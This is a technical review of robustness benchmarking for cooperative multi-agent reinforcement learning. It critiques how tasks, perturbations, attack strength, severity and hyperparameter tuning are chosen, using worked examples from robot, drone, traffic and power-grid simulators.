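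When fixed programs replaced two of the four agents, the scores fell to 4.04 for agents that could see and 4.62 for blind ones. The researchers then trained new agents from scratch with partners that repeated a cycle of actions, starting at a random point each time. Agents with memory learned to predict these partners, while blind agents failed. The learning algorithm could use observations, but the original game did little to reward this. Blind agents also earned nontrivial returns in parts of MaBrax, a set of tasks in which several agents control the joints of one simulated robot.

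A larger audit by much the same team covers 37 scenarios. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, trained teams with and without memory, using ten seeds and tuning the hyperparameters for each scenario. They used MAPPO and IPPO, a version of it in which each agent has its own critic. Memory reliably improved returns in 16 scenarios, or 43%. They also measured whether one agent's private information helps predict what another agent does:

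$$\mathbb{I}\big(\tau^i_{t-1}, o^i_t;\; a^j_t \;\big|\; \tau^j_{t-1}, o^j_t\big)$$

Here $\tau^i_{t-1}$ is agent $i$'s record up to the previous step, $o^i_t$ is its current observation, and $a^j_t$ is agent $j$'s action. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}$ is how much agent $i$'s record and observation reduce uncertainty about $a^j_t$ when agent $j$'s own record and observation are already known. It is zero if agent $i$'s information adds nothing.

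| Group of scenarios | Memory improves return | Teammate's information helps predict actions |
|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX, original SMAC maps | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX, SMACv2-style maps | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

SMAX is a faster imitation of SMAC, Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and Overcooked is a cooking game. The second version of Overcooked deliberately hides information from teammates, and the increase in passing scenarios from 1 in 5 to 9 in 11 suggests that the measure detects this. The SMACv2-style maps show no such increase over the originals, though three maps is a small sample. The threshold for a positive result in the last column is also low, because a scenario passes if its value exceeds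 the average from shuffled data, which an unrelated pair of agents would do about half the time.

The memory column is hard to interpret. In 2025, Tessera and colleagues took the equal scores of Hanabi agents with and without memory as a sign that players can succeed without memory. In 2026, they wrote that IPPO and MAPPO do not use memory well in Hanabi. Both explanations fit the scores, but only the first is a fault in the environment. A gain from memory is also ambiguous, because a network with memory can count steps, and the step count was all that the open-loop policies needed in SMAC.

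Tessera and colleagues also tested the connection with robustness directly, by adding increasing amounts of random noise to the observations of agents without memory in two MPE tasks. Returns fell more in the task where actions depended more closely on current observations. Two tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the result is in the expected direction. Tessera and colleagues also point out that a team relying on fixed conventions may withstand sensor noise yet fail when the environment or its partners change. A benchmark full of tasks where teams can rely on such conventions would show that robustness does not carry over from one modality to another, which is one of the main claims from the sweep by Li and colleagues. The same checks would therefore be worth running on the tasks in that sweep.

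### Four simulators and their weights

Li and colleagues describe their four environments as "real-world", in contrast to the games that most researchers use. All four are simulators, with different connections to reality:

- Two-handed manipulation has six tasks. Two simulated robot hands, each with 24 degrees of freedom, push a block, swing a cup, turn objects, stack blocks, and throw and catch in two different positions.
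- Quadrotor swarms also has six tasks, in which small drones fly to their goals, sometimes among obstacles or through another group of drones. Li and colleagues state that policies from this simulator and the robot-hand one can transfer directly to physical robots with the same dynamics.
- Traffic has three tasks. One is the grid of 25 signals, and in the other two a line of vehicles must catch up with a leader or slow down behind it.
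- Voltage control has three tasks on power networks of different sizes, with 6, 22 and 38 agents. The agents adjust solar-power equipment to keep voltages within safe limits, and the scenarios use real public data.

The traffic simulator also includes a task with 28 junctions based on the real street network of Monaco. Li and colleagues left it out because its agents have different kinds of observations and actions. The remaining signal task uses an artificial grid, even though their overview gives "real-world traffic" as the data source. Leaving out Monaco also removed a useful test of how well their advice applies to teams whose agents differ. The paper describes the traffic agents as heterogeneous in one place and homogeneous in another.

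Several of the 18 tasks are close variants of each other. One drone task, in which all drones share a goal, is a special case of another in which the goals are some distance apart, and a third is the shared-goal task with obstacles added. These are reasonable variations for studying drones, but each counts as much in the average as the only traffic-signal task.

To find hyperparameters that help in general, Li and colleagues give every task equal weight. The two robotics environments supply 12 of the 18 tasks, so they make up two thirds of the average. Traffic signals, the example that comes closest to everyday city life, make up less than 6%. Let $e_H$, $e_Q$, $e_T$ and $e_V$ be the average effects of some change on hands, quadrotors, traffic and voltage. The two obvious averages are

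$$\bar e_{\text{task}} = \frac{6e_H + 6e_Q + 3e_T + 3e_V}{18}, \qquad \bar e_{\text{env}} = \frac{e_H + e_Q + e_T + e_V}{4}$$

Suppose that a new setting improves robustness by 10% in both robotics environments and reduces it by 15% in traffic and voltage control:

| Environment | Effect | Weight if tasks count equally | Weight if environments count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-handed manipulation | +10% | 33.3% | 25% |
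| Quadrotor swarms | +10% | 33.3% | 25% |
| Traffic | −15% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Voltage control | −15% | 16.7% | 25% |
| Average effect | | +1.7% | −2.5% |

The same results would make the setting a recommended practice under one weighting and harmful under the other. If the effects are equal within each pair of environments, the two weightings give opposite signs whenever the loss on the networks is larger than the gain in robotics but less than twice as large. The example is invented, but some hyperparameters do help in one environment and hurt in another.

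Weighting each environment equally is not automatically fairer, because it would give each voltage task twice the influence of each drone task, and the choice of four environments is itself a matter of convenience. An electricity company should ignore both averages and look at the voltage results. Other readers would probably find it most useful to see one result per environment, followed by an average whose weights the designer explains. Li and colleagues give separate results by environment when they report the gains from tuning each task.

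### Wider environments and closer measurements

Newer benchmarks offer kinds of cooperation that the sweep does not cover. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) places agents in randomly generated worlds where, over thousands of steps, they gather resources, make tools and fight. One person can finish the original single-player game, so the benchmark also includes a version with three specialised roles. Only the Miner can make pickaxes, only the Forager can collect food and water, and only the Warrior can make the better swords, so the agents must trade to survive.

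In the version without special roles, MAPPO earned less than 15% of the maximum reward after a billion steps. Better algorithms could score much higher, but such a low score can be a poor starting point for measuring robustness, because it can't fall much further. In the version with roles, MAPPO traded more than the other two algorithms but had the lowest final return. The returns were close and came from only three seeds, so the ranking is uncertain. Even so, more visible cooperation evidently doesn't always bring more reward.

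Craftax also runs quickly. Training three agents with IPPO for 250 million steps takes 52 minutes on one GPU, so a billion steps would take about three and a half hours. The sweep used roughly 75 GPU hours per trained policy, including evaluations. The hardware and workloads differ too much for an exact comparison, but a designer who chooses slow, detailed simulators will be able to run fewer seeds with the same compute.

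Hinckeldey, Fosong and colleagues (2025) explicitly trade detail for speed in *Assistax*. In its five tasks, a robot helps a simulated person with scratching, tooth brushing, feeding, washing or moving an arm. To make the simulator fast, they switch off some collisions and use rigid bodies with simple shapes, which rules out cloth and other soft materials.

Assistax also comes closer than most benchmarks to having a stated population. For each task, the researchers trained 630 simulated people with various disabilities and preferences, such as how hard the robot should press, and split them into separate groups for training and testing the robot. Robots did worse with unfamiliar partners who had new combinations of preferences, but the gap was much smaller when the training and test groups were similar. A report of a score with unfamiliar partners therefore needs to describe how they differ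 from the training partners.

A designer can also learn more from existing tasks by measuring how a team achieves its return. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) call this process-aware evaluation in *Coordination Matters*. They recorded how often agents get in each other's way, complete joint tasks, share the work and waste time. In their main environment, agents choose jobs at different locations. If two choose the same job, the nearer one keeps it and the other loses a step.

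They made 276 pairwise comparisons of algorithms across nine versions of this environment. In 121 of them, the two algorithms' average returns were within 1% of each other. Yet in 31 of these 121, one algorithm produced at least twice as many conflicts as the other, and in 38 one produced at least twice as much forced idling. Penalizing conflicts during training reduced the conflict rate by 22.4% for one algorithm, 11.7% for QMIX and 3.8% for a third, while return on the original task changed by less than 0.4%.

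Cardei and colleagues conclude that return hides important differences in coordination. Their penalty experiment also supports another interpretation, that conflicts in this environment reduce return so little that agents have hardly any reason to avoid them. A robustness benchmark could help decide between these interpretations with a test the paper doesn't include. If, among teams with equal clean returns, those with more conflicts lose more return when a perturbation makes every step matter, then the conflicts were an early sign of fragility.

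Process measures can mislead when read alone. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO had far fewer blocked movements than IPPO, but its robots also did much less work, which leaves fewer chances to collide. They made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, compared with 2.7 for IPPO.

### Criteria for a task list

A task in a cooperative benchmark should require coordination. To check this, the designer can hide all information about teammates, retrain the agents, and see whether the return falls. If it doesn't, the agents may still be coordinating through a convention, which the designer can test by forming teams from agents trained with different seeds. If the return doesn't fall in either test, the agents are probably solving separate problems with a shared reward. Two drones with goals far apart could come close to this.

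Each task should also require observation, at least if the benchmark includes sensor noise. Training open-loop policies with one algorithm would take 18 × 5 = 90 runs in a sweep the size of Li and colleagues', about 3% of the 3,060 trained policies. Comparing networks with and without memory would need no extra runs, because network type is already one of the 15 hyperparameters. A task that agents can solve without observations may still be useful for testing perturbations of actions or the environment, but it should not count towards the average for observation noise.

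Scores on each task should be able to fall as well as rise. A perturbation can barely lower the default team's score if that team is hardly better than an untrained one, and improvements cannot show in the score if every algorithm already wins almost every time. A short pilot study can identify both kinds of task before the main sweep.

Benchmark designers should fix the list of environments, including the version of each simulator, before anyone sees the main results. Gorsane and colleagues found that published scores for QMIX on the same SMAC map varied widely, partly because studies used different versions of the environment. They recommend that the creators of an environment specify a compulsory minimum set of tasks. Randomly generated tasks need a fixed generator and a common set of test cases, since generating new test cases for each study can make small differences between algorithms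 harder to detect.

Finally, the designer should state the population of tasks the benchmark is meant to represent and weight the environments to match it. For the sweep, this population might be described as "simulated robot manipulation and drone flight, vehicle and signal control, and voltage regulation, with teams of 2 to 38 mostly similar agents". Whether a finding extends beyond these tasks is uncertain, but the designer can partly check this with the existing data by leaving out each of the four environments in turn and recomputing the result from the other three. If a recommendation reverses when the drone environment is left out, it depends on the drone results and should be limited to drones.

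## Choosing the perturbations

A team can be robust to noisy sensors and still fail when one motor slips, so the choice of perturbations affects a benchmark's conclusions as much as the choice of tasks. Researchers have tested more kinds of perturbation over time. In 2022, Guo and colleagues perturbed the states, actions and rewards of teams in StarCraft battles. Robust-Gymnasium, which Shangding Gu and colleagues published in 2025, covers observations, actions, rewards and the environment's dynamics. According to a comparison by Chen and colleagues, it also includes task changes and combined perturbations, but not delays.

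Li and colleagues test 13 types of perturbation, which differ in where the perturbation enters (observations, actions or the environment), how it is chosen, and which agents it affects. None of the types changes the reward, because the tested policies are frozen and a false reward can only mislead agents that are still learning.

### Three questions, 13 types

| What chooses the perturbation | Observations | Actions |
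|---|---|---|
| Chance | Random noise in the readings | Random actions in place of some of the agent's own |
| A greedy attacker, one step at a time | The small change in readings that most alters the agent's behaviour | The action that looks worst at that moment |
| A trained attacker | False readings that do the most damage over an episode | Actions that do the most damage over an episode |

Each of the six combinations comes in two versions, one that perturbs all agents and one that perturbs a single agent, which makes 12 types. The thirteenth changes the environment, which all the agents share.

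In the traffic example, random noise might make a detector report 14 cars instead of 12. The greedy attacker is more deliberate. It can read the weights of the policy network, and it searches for false readings $\tilde o$, within a permitted distance $\epsilon$ of the true readings $o$, that solve

$$\max_{\tilde o}\; D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid o)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde o)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the policy's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width $\sigma$ around a mean $\mu$, the divergence equals $(\mu(o) - \mu(\tilde o))^2 / 2\sigma^2$, so the attacker pushes the mean action as far as it can without checking whether the new action is worse. For example, a greedy attacker might make a signal hold its green phase too long on a street where this hardly matters.

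A trained attacker uses reinforcement learning to reduce the team's total reward, so it can plan ahead and wait until a queue is about to block the next junction. Li and colleagues describe two ways to build an attacker that falsifies observations. The attacker can output the false readings directly, or it can choose an action for its victim and use a gradient search to find readings that produce that action. The second way is usually easier to learn because agents tend to have fewer actions than readings.

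Perturbations of actions replace the agent's policy some of the time:

$$\pi_{\text{perturbed}} = (1 - \epsilon)\,\pi + \epsilon\,\hat\pi$$

At each step the agent follows its own policy $\pi$ with probability $1 - \epsilon$ and the perturbing policy $\hat\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$. The greedy version of $\hat\pi$ depends on the algorithm. It takes the lowest-valued action if the algorithm has learned a value for each action, and otherwise the action that $\pi$ was least likely to choose. MADDPG's critics estimate the value of actions, while those in MAPPO and HAPPO normally estimate only the value of the state, so "greedy" probably refers to two different attacks. If $\pi$ has a bell-shaped distribution over actions, the least likely action is at the end of the permitted range furthest from the most likely action, and it may do little harm.

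In addition to these three questions, Chen and colleagues specify timing, meaning how often the simulator redraws a perturbation and whether its strength changes during an episode. Suppose a policy with memory averages 25 readings from one sensor. If the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging reduces that standard deviation to 0.02, but a constant error of 0.1 stays at 0.1. A team that copes well with fresh noise at every step may therefore still be vulnerable to one badly calibrated sensor.

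### Size and damage

Li and colleagues use a size of $\epsilon = 0.1$ when a perturbation affects all agents and 0.2 when it affects one. Agent scope and size therefore change together, and a difference between the two conditions could come from either. For actions, $\epsilon$ is a probability, so the expected number of replaced actions per step is easy to work out:

| Task | Agents | All agents at 0.1 | One agent at 0.2 | Ratio |
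|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-handed manipulation | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Smallest voltage network | 6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 |
| Traffic-signal grid | 25 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| Largest voltage network | 38 | 3.8 | 0.2 | 19 |

With two robot hands, both versions replace the same number of actions. On the largest network, the version with the smaller nominal size replaces 19 times as many actions as the other. Averaging over tasks mixes these different comparisons. Testing both scopes at both sizes would separate the effects of scope and size, but would require 12 more robustness evaluations per policy.

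The published sizes are also inconsistent. In the appendix, the trained attacker controls a single agent's actions with probability 1, compared with 0.2 in the main text. A sample command for perturbing one agent's observations sets the size to 0.1, but the main text gives 0.2. Anyone reproducing the sweep should check the values in the code for each run.

Sizes are even harder to compare between observations and actions. An observation size of 0.1 is a distance between true and false readings, while an action size of 0.1 means that one action in ten is not the agent's own choice. The effect of a given size also varies among observations. Grid voltages normally stay within a few per cent of their nominal value, so an error of 0.1 times that value would hide most of what an agent needs to know. An error of 0.1 metres in the distance to a goal across the room would matter much less. Chen and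 colleagues partly address this by scaling the noise for each reading by that reading's normal spread.

Scaling perturbations by how much they change the input still doesn't equalise the damage they do. When Chen and colleagues tested their camera-guided robot policy, the strongest blur changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third. A change in brightness altered the same images seven times as much but barely reduced performance. A benchmark therefore needs to measure severity, the performance that a perturbation removes, separately from the change in input.

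A designer can match perturbations on severity by trying several sizes on a reference team. In this invented example, the team's clean return is 100:

| Size | Return with observation noise | Return with random actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 97 | 88 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 75 |
| 0.2 | 75 | 45 |

At a size of 0.1, random actions do two and a half times as much damage as observation noise. Observation noise of 0.2 and random actions at 0.1 each cost 25 points, so comparing them at those sizes is fairer. The designer should use the same two sizes for every team. Adjusting them separately for each algorithm until all of them lose 25 points would erase the differences the benchmark is meant to measure.

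Matching at one point can still favour a team that does well there. One team might hold up under moderate noise but collapse under stronger noise, and end up behind a team that declines steadily. A damage curve, which plots return against perturbation size, shows both patterns. The sweep includes eight perturbations of observations or actions that need no trained attacker. Testing each at five sizes instead of one would add 32 robustness evaluations per policy and no training. Curves for trained attackers take more compute, since the best attack at one size may not be the best at another.

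The horizontal axis of a damage curve also needs a consistent meaning. Chen and colleagues sort their perturbations into four levels by distance from normal conditions. For gravity, the levels range from a 10% change at the mildest to a 40% change at the harshest. In a maze task, however, the four levels of the action attack include different kinds of attack, which have no common scale. An average over everything at the harshest level therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of damage.

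### When an attack fails

Li and colleagues call their trained attacks "optimal", which describes the aim better than the result. The attacker is itself a reinforcement-learning agent, with its own seed and hyperparameters, and it can fail to learn. Let $J_k$ be the team's return under attacker $k$, and let $J^*$ be its return under the strongest attack allowed. Then

$$J^* \le \min_k J_k$$

A team's return under any attack is an upper limit on its worst-case return, and a weak attack can leave that limit far too high. Suppose a team's return is 90 against a trained attacker and 80 against random actions taken equally often. The trained attacker has not found the worst case, because acting at random would have lowered the return further. A careful benchmark would train several attackers with equal effort against every team and report the lowest return, along with the returns under the simpler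 attacks.

Greedy attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change in the input changes the output fastest, so they can also fail when the gradient nearly vanishes. This happens with sigmoid and tanh, two of the activation functions in the sweep, because they become almost flat for large inputs. A network that uses them could look robust only because the attacker gets no useful signal. One check is to test the network on false readings that fool a different one. If these do more damage than the direct attack, the direct attack was weak.

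An effective attack can also miss an important weakness. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang et al., 2026) divides StarCraft teams into two groups and attacks the connection between them. The attack hides the parts of each group's observations that reveal most about the other group's actions, and replaces some agents' actions with ones as unrelated as possible to what the other group does. Teams trained against gradient-based observation attacks, or against an attack on action values, often did well against the attack they had trained against, but their performance fell sharply against this one.

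Unreliable value estimates may be part of the explanation. Lee and colleagues used QMIX, which combines the agents' values through a mixing network in which a higher value for one agent can never lower the team's value. This constraint can make the estimates for poor actions unreliable. When an attacker chose the lowest-valued action, units often just moved back and forth. Under the new attack they retreated, which broke up the team more effectively. The greedy action attack in the sweep also uses learned values where it can, but MADDPG's critics have no such mixing network, so the attack may not share this weakness.

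Lee and colleagues then trained teams against their own attack and against two variants of it, and tested them with one randomly chosen unit disabled:

| Treatment of the selected observations in training | Win rate on `8m` | Win rate on `MMM` |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Random noise | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| Gradient-based false readings | 38.5% | 77.6% |

Setting the readings to zero worked best on both maps, but the order of random noise and gradient-based readings reversed between them. The results are for the researchers' own method, with one setting chosen by a search on the task, so they are weak evidence for a general ranking of defences. They do show that no single attack, even a sophisticated one, can replace the others.

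### What the environment ranges change

For the thirteenth type, Li and colleagues draw simulator parameters at random from a list of ranges. The main text gives mass and velocity as examples. The list has 36 entries and none of them is a mass, but it does include several parameters that have little to do with physical conditions:

| Parameter | Range | What a lower score would reflect |
|---|---|---|
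| Size of obstacles for drones | 0.7 to 1.3 | Trouble flying among larger obstacles |
| Electricity demand | 0.7 to 1.3 | Trouble regulating the grid under a different load |
| Starting rotation of a robot hand | −0.5 to 0.5 | Trouble starting from an unusual pose |
| Offset added to voltage-control actions | −0.5 to 0.5 | Trouble with badly calibrated equipment |
| Reward for a drone collision | −0.3 to 0.3 | A different price for the same collisions |
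| Upper voltage limit | 0.705 to 1.305 | A different definition of a safe voltage |
| Length of a drone episode | 10 to 20 seconds | More or less time in which to collect rewards |
| Probability of sampling from a replay buffer | 0.5 to 1 | Nothing, if it affects only training |

Five entries change reward weights: three penalties for drones, the weight on rotation for robot hands, and one that appears to set the importance of reactive power in voltage control. Suppose a drone team earns 100 points for reaching its goals and loses 1 point for each of 20 collisions, so its return is 80. If the penalty varies between 0.7 and 1.3, the worst of 50 draws will be close to 74, even though the drones fly exactly as before. Varying the weights is a good way to check whether a ranking of teams depends on them, but it measures a property of the score rather than of the teams' behavior. The range for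 collisions, −0.3 to 0.3, is also ambiguous. It could be an adjustment that only makes the usual penalty larger or smaller, or it could be the reward itself, in which case half the draws would reward the drones for crashing.

Episode length has a similar problem. Longer episodes will produce the worst scores if most rewards are negative, and shorter ones will if most are positive. A fair comparison would use the average reward per second or give the clean baseline the same episode length. The replay buffer normally stores past experience for training, so its sampling probability should have no effect on a frozen policy. If this simulator uses the buffer to restart from stored situations, the parameter changes the starting state, which is a legitimate but different perturbation.

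The voltage limits could produce an impossible task. The upper limit ranges from 0.705 to 1.305 and the lower one from 0.65 to 1.25. If the simulator draws them independently, the upper limit falls below the lower one with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{0.055}{0.6}\right)^2 \approx 0.41$$

where 0.055 is the distance between the two ranges and 0.6 is the width of each. In about 20 of 50 episodes, then, no voltage would count as safe, and the worst of the 50 would very probably come from one of these episodes. The code may rule out such combinations, but the published ranges do not.

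Some entries are also hard to assign to a single modality. The offset in the table perturbs every agent's actions at once. Judging by their names, the traffic parameters `norm_wave` and `norm_wait` seem to be constants that scale the agents' readings, which would make them observation perturbations.

For the robot hands, six of the nine entries alter the starting pose or motion, which could be a demanding test. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano. It disturbs the initial hand pose, gravity, friction, observations, actions and rewards. Disturbances of the hand pose and the actions hurt performance most, while gravity and friction generally mattered less. This ranking depends on how large each disturbance was, and the benchmark keeps its robustness tests separate from its multi-agent ones, so it is weak evidence about teams.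 It is still a reason to report results for starting positions separately from results for physical conditions.

The benchmark should also save the parameter values used in each episode. When nine or ten parameters change at once, the worst score alone is not enough to identify which of them caused it.

### Whether robustness carries over

Li and colleagues correlated their trained teams' robustness scores across all 78 pairs of the 13 perturbation types. Correlations were lower when the two types came from different modalities than when both perturbed observations or both perturbed actions. Correlations also differed between agent scopes, and the results for resilience were similar. They report that these differences are statistically significant and conclude that robustness does not carry over between modalities or scopes. They call the perturbations "uncorrelated" in their headings, which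 overstates the result, since a lower correlation can still be well above zero.

Severity complicates the comparison. Let $C$ be a team's clean return, and let $D_u$ and $D_v$ be its losses under perturbations $u$ and $v$. Suppose that the losses have nothing to do with each other or with clean return, so that no robustness carries over at all. The correlation between the two perturbed returns is then

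$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sqrt{(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_u^2)(\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_v^2)}}$$

where $\sigma_C$, $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ are the standard deviations of clean return and of the two losses. With $\sigma_C = 10$:

| Spread of losses under $u$ | Spread of losses under $v$ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.10 |

Scores under two mild perturbations can correlate almost perfectly just because better teams score higher under both, while scores under a mild and a severe perturbation will correlate weakly. If perturbations within a modality tend to be similarly severe, some of the pattern in the sweep could come from severity alone. Environment scores also use the worst of 50 episodes, which adds noise and probably lowers their correlations with everything else. Correlating the losses $D_u$ and $D_v$, with a separate clean evaluation for each, would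 be more informative.

The differences between algorithms are better evidence that modalities matter. MADDPG did better than MAPPO and HAPPO under action perturbations but worse under observation perturbations. A general effect of severity would not reverse the order, although the different greedy attacks on actions might contribute to the reversal. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of MAPPO and HAPPO under observation perturbations to their centralised critic, which is unconvincing because MADDPG has one too.

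The main sweep also trained its teams without perturbations, so these correlations concern robustness that arose by accident. They don't show whether robustness from deliberate training carries over to other perturbations. Li and colleagues mention two earlier methods where it did not. One made teams robust to perturbed actions but left them vulnerable to perturbed observations. The other protected teams against small perturbations of all agents, but the teams failed under large perturbations of one agent. The second example again changes both the size of the perturbation and the number of agents perturbed.

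Chen and colleagues tested algorithms built for robustness on a larger scale, though mainly with single agents. Their benchmark contains 17 such algorithms and 273 perturbation configurations: 220 in the main comparison, 44 that isolate individual sources of disturbance, and 9 in further tests that include combinations. They conclude that the type of disturbance an algorithm is designed to resist does not reliably predict which types it handles well.

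The detailed results are more encouraging than that conclusion suggests. In the isolated tests, mostly on the one-legged Hopper robot, an algorithm trained under randomly varied physics did best when the physics changed, as intended, and also when there were delays. Another, trained against false observations, did best under both observation and action perturbations. Among algorithms that learn only from recorded data, the best one varied with the source of perturbation.

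An algorithm can also lead on a target it was not designed for because it extends a strong standard algorithm. One family in the benchmark, which learns to predict future events from recorded data, scored 9.8 points above the average of the standard algorithms but only 2.5 above the one it extends, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 4.9. Comparing each defended team with the same algorithm undefended, under every perturbation, tests whether a defence carries over.

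Together, these studies support testing each modality and scope separately, although the results on Hopper suggest that robustness sometimes carries over.

### Failures outside the 13 types

The traffic signals in the sweep receive messages from neighbouring junctions. Noise in the observations may slightly alter a message, but none of the 13 types makes one arrive late or disappear. Bansal and Gangwani (2026), in *AgentComm-Bench*, test six communication problems, each at 11 levels: delays, lost messages, low bandwidth, unsynchronised clocks, outdated information and conflicting sensor data. In one task, a coordinator tells four agents on a 20-by-20 grid where to go next:

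| Condition | Waypoints reached |
|---|---|
| Perfect communication | 96.7% |
| Delay of 500 milliseconds | 65.8% |
| 80% of messages lost | 10.0% |
| Information not refreshed for 20 steps | 2.5% |
| No communication | 3.6% |

Sending every message twice raised the result under 80% message loss to 21.9%. If losses are independent, the chance of losing both copies is 0.8², or 64%, compared with 80% for a single copy. The agents appear to follow fixed rules, so the figures measure how much the task depends on messages rather than how well learned teams cope with losing them. The team without communication gets a perfect robustness score because it has no messages to lose.

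The same fault can be harmless in another task. When Bansal and Gangwani had four agents combine their detections of objects, lost messages made no difference because each agent could see well by itself. But the agents accepted any detection a teammate reported, so outdated or conflicting reports filled the shared map with false objects. Accuracy fell from 95.8 to 14.0 out of 100.

When Chen and colleagues delayed the Hopper robot's actions by just one or two control steps (8 to 16 milliseconds), two of their strongest robust algorithms lost about two thirds of their score, because the robot balances on one leg and falls if it reacts late. Combining delays with changes in physics and noisy actions reduced performance more than any one of these alone. The 13 types of perturbation include no combinations except environment parameters that vary together.

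An agent can also stop working altogether. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) studied drones that collect data from ground sensors. They trained one policy with teams of one to eight drones and another with teams of exactly five. They then tested both with five drones, giving each drone a fixed probability of permanent failure at every step but always leaving at least one in the air. As this probability rose, the success rate of the fixed-size policy fell sharply, while the variable-size policy kept succeeding. At the extreme, four drones fail after the first step and one must finish the mission alone, a situation that only the variable-size policy had been trained on.

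Training with actual failures brought no consistent benefit. Policies trained with failure probabilities of 0, 0.0005 and 0.002 per step all completed at least 98.9% of missions in every test. In tests without failures, their average completion times were 31.2, 36.2 and 32.9 seconds, respectively. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the slower 36.2-second average could easily be due to chance. The tests were also fairly mild, since even at 0.002 a drone has an 82% chance of surviving 100 steps. The simulator immediately removed lost drones from their teammates' observations, whereas real drones might have to infer whether a teammate that stops transmitting has crashed or only lost its radio.

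Replacing a teammate creates another kind of failure. In the action perturbations for all agents, each agent still follows its usual policy 90% of the time, so its teammates can mostly rely on what they learned together. A new partner may be competent and still never do what its teammates expect. In the game Tessera and colleagues designed, returns fell by more than half when fixed programs replaced two of the four agents. A benchmark can test this with little extra compute by forming mixed teams from policies it has already trained with different seeds.

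Finally, some teams fail without any perturbation. Two drones may occasionally wait for each other forever, even though the team's average return is excellent. Gross and colleagues count episodes below a fixed threshold, which works just as well on clean episodes. If a team fails in 4% of clean episodes and 5% of perturbed ones, the perturbation accounts for only one percentage point.

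## Choosing which hyperparameters to vary, and how

Three studies from 2020 and 2021 compared many of the same cooperative algorithms and disagreed about which were best. Much of the disagreement arose because the researchers had tuned the older algorithms more thoroughly in some studies than in others.

Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) ran nine algorithms on 25 tasks, including five SMAC maps and three simulated warehouse tasks, in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*. For each algorithm, they searched a grid of hyperparameters on one task per environment, with three seeds per setting, and used the best setting for all the other tasks in that environment. The final comparison used five seeds. MAPPO, QMIX and VDN earned similar returns on most of the SMAC maps, and simple independent learning beat all three on one map. On one of the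 warehouse tasks, where rewards are rare, MAPPO scored 49.42 and QMIX scored 0.30.

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) found a clearer winner on SMAC. They retuned QMIX with a grid search as large as MAPPO's, then ran both on 23 maps with six seeds. One version of MAPPO had a median win rate at least as high as QMIX's on every map.

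In *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021) showed how much better QMIX could do. They varied the optimiser (the rule for updating the network's weights), the network size, the amount of stored experience and the length of random exploration. In the table, the win rates for MAPPO and for QMIX after an equal search come from Yu and colleagues, and the rest come from Hu and colleagues.

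| Map | MAPPO | QMIX, equal search | QMIX, untuned | QMIX, common setting | QMIX, tuned for each map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `corridor` | 100% | 84.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| `6h_vs_8z` | 88.3% | 9.4% | 0% | 84% | 93% |
| `27m_vs_30m` | 93.8% | 39.1% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| `3s5z_vs_3s6z` | 84.4% | 82.8% | 3% | 75% | 93% |

On `6h_vs_8z`, MAPPO leads one tuned version of QMIX by 79 points and the other by 4. The two groups summarised win rates differently, so small gaps mean little, but the drop from 79 points to 4 is hard to explain without tuning. Even when every algorithm gets an equally large search, the search can miss the values that one of them needs. The "common setting" also had one exception, a longer exploration period that Hu and colleagues used on `6h_vs_8z`, where exploration mattered most.

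Hu and colleagues then ran the same kind of search for several of QMIX's successors, whose inventors had reported improvements over QMIX. QMIX had the highest average, 94.9%, against 92.7% for the best successor and 91.2% for the simpler VDN. This undermines the claim that the successors are better, but it is weaker evidence that QMIX is best. Its lead over VDN comes almost entirely from `3s5z_vs_3s6z`, where QMIX won 75% of battles and VDN 43%. On the other eight SMAC maps, QMIX averaged 96.8% and VDN 96.4%. `3s5z_vs_3s6z` was also one of the two maps on which Hu and colleagues had chosen the settings.

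### Equal tuning effort

Suppose two algorithms have the same distribution of scores across all reasonable hyperparameter settings, normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 10, and the researcher can measure every score without error. Trying one setting of the old algorithm gives an expected score of 50, while trying 20 settings of the new one and keeping the best gives about 68.7. The new algorithm appears to be almost 19 points better, and running more seeds would not shrink the gap, because the chosen setting really does score higher. If both algorithms get 20 tries, the expected difference is zero.

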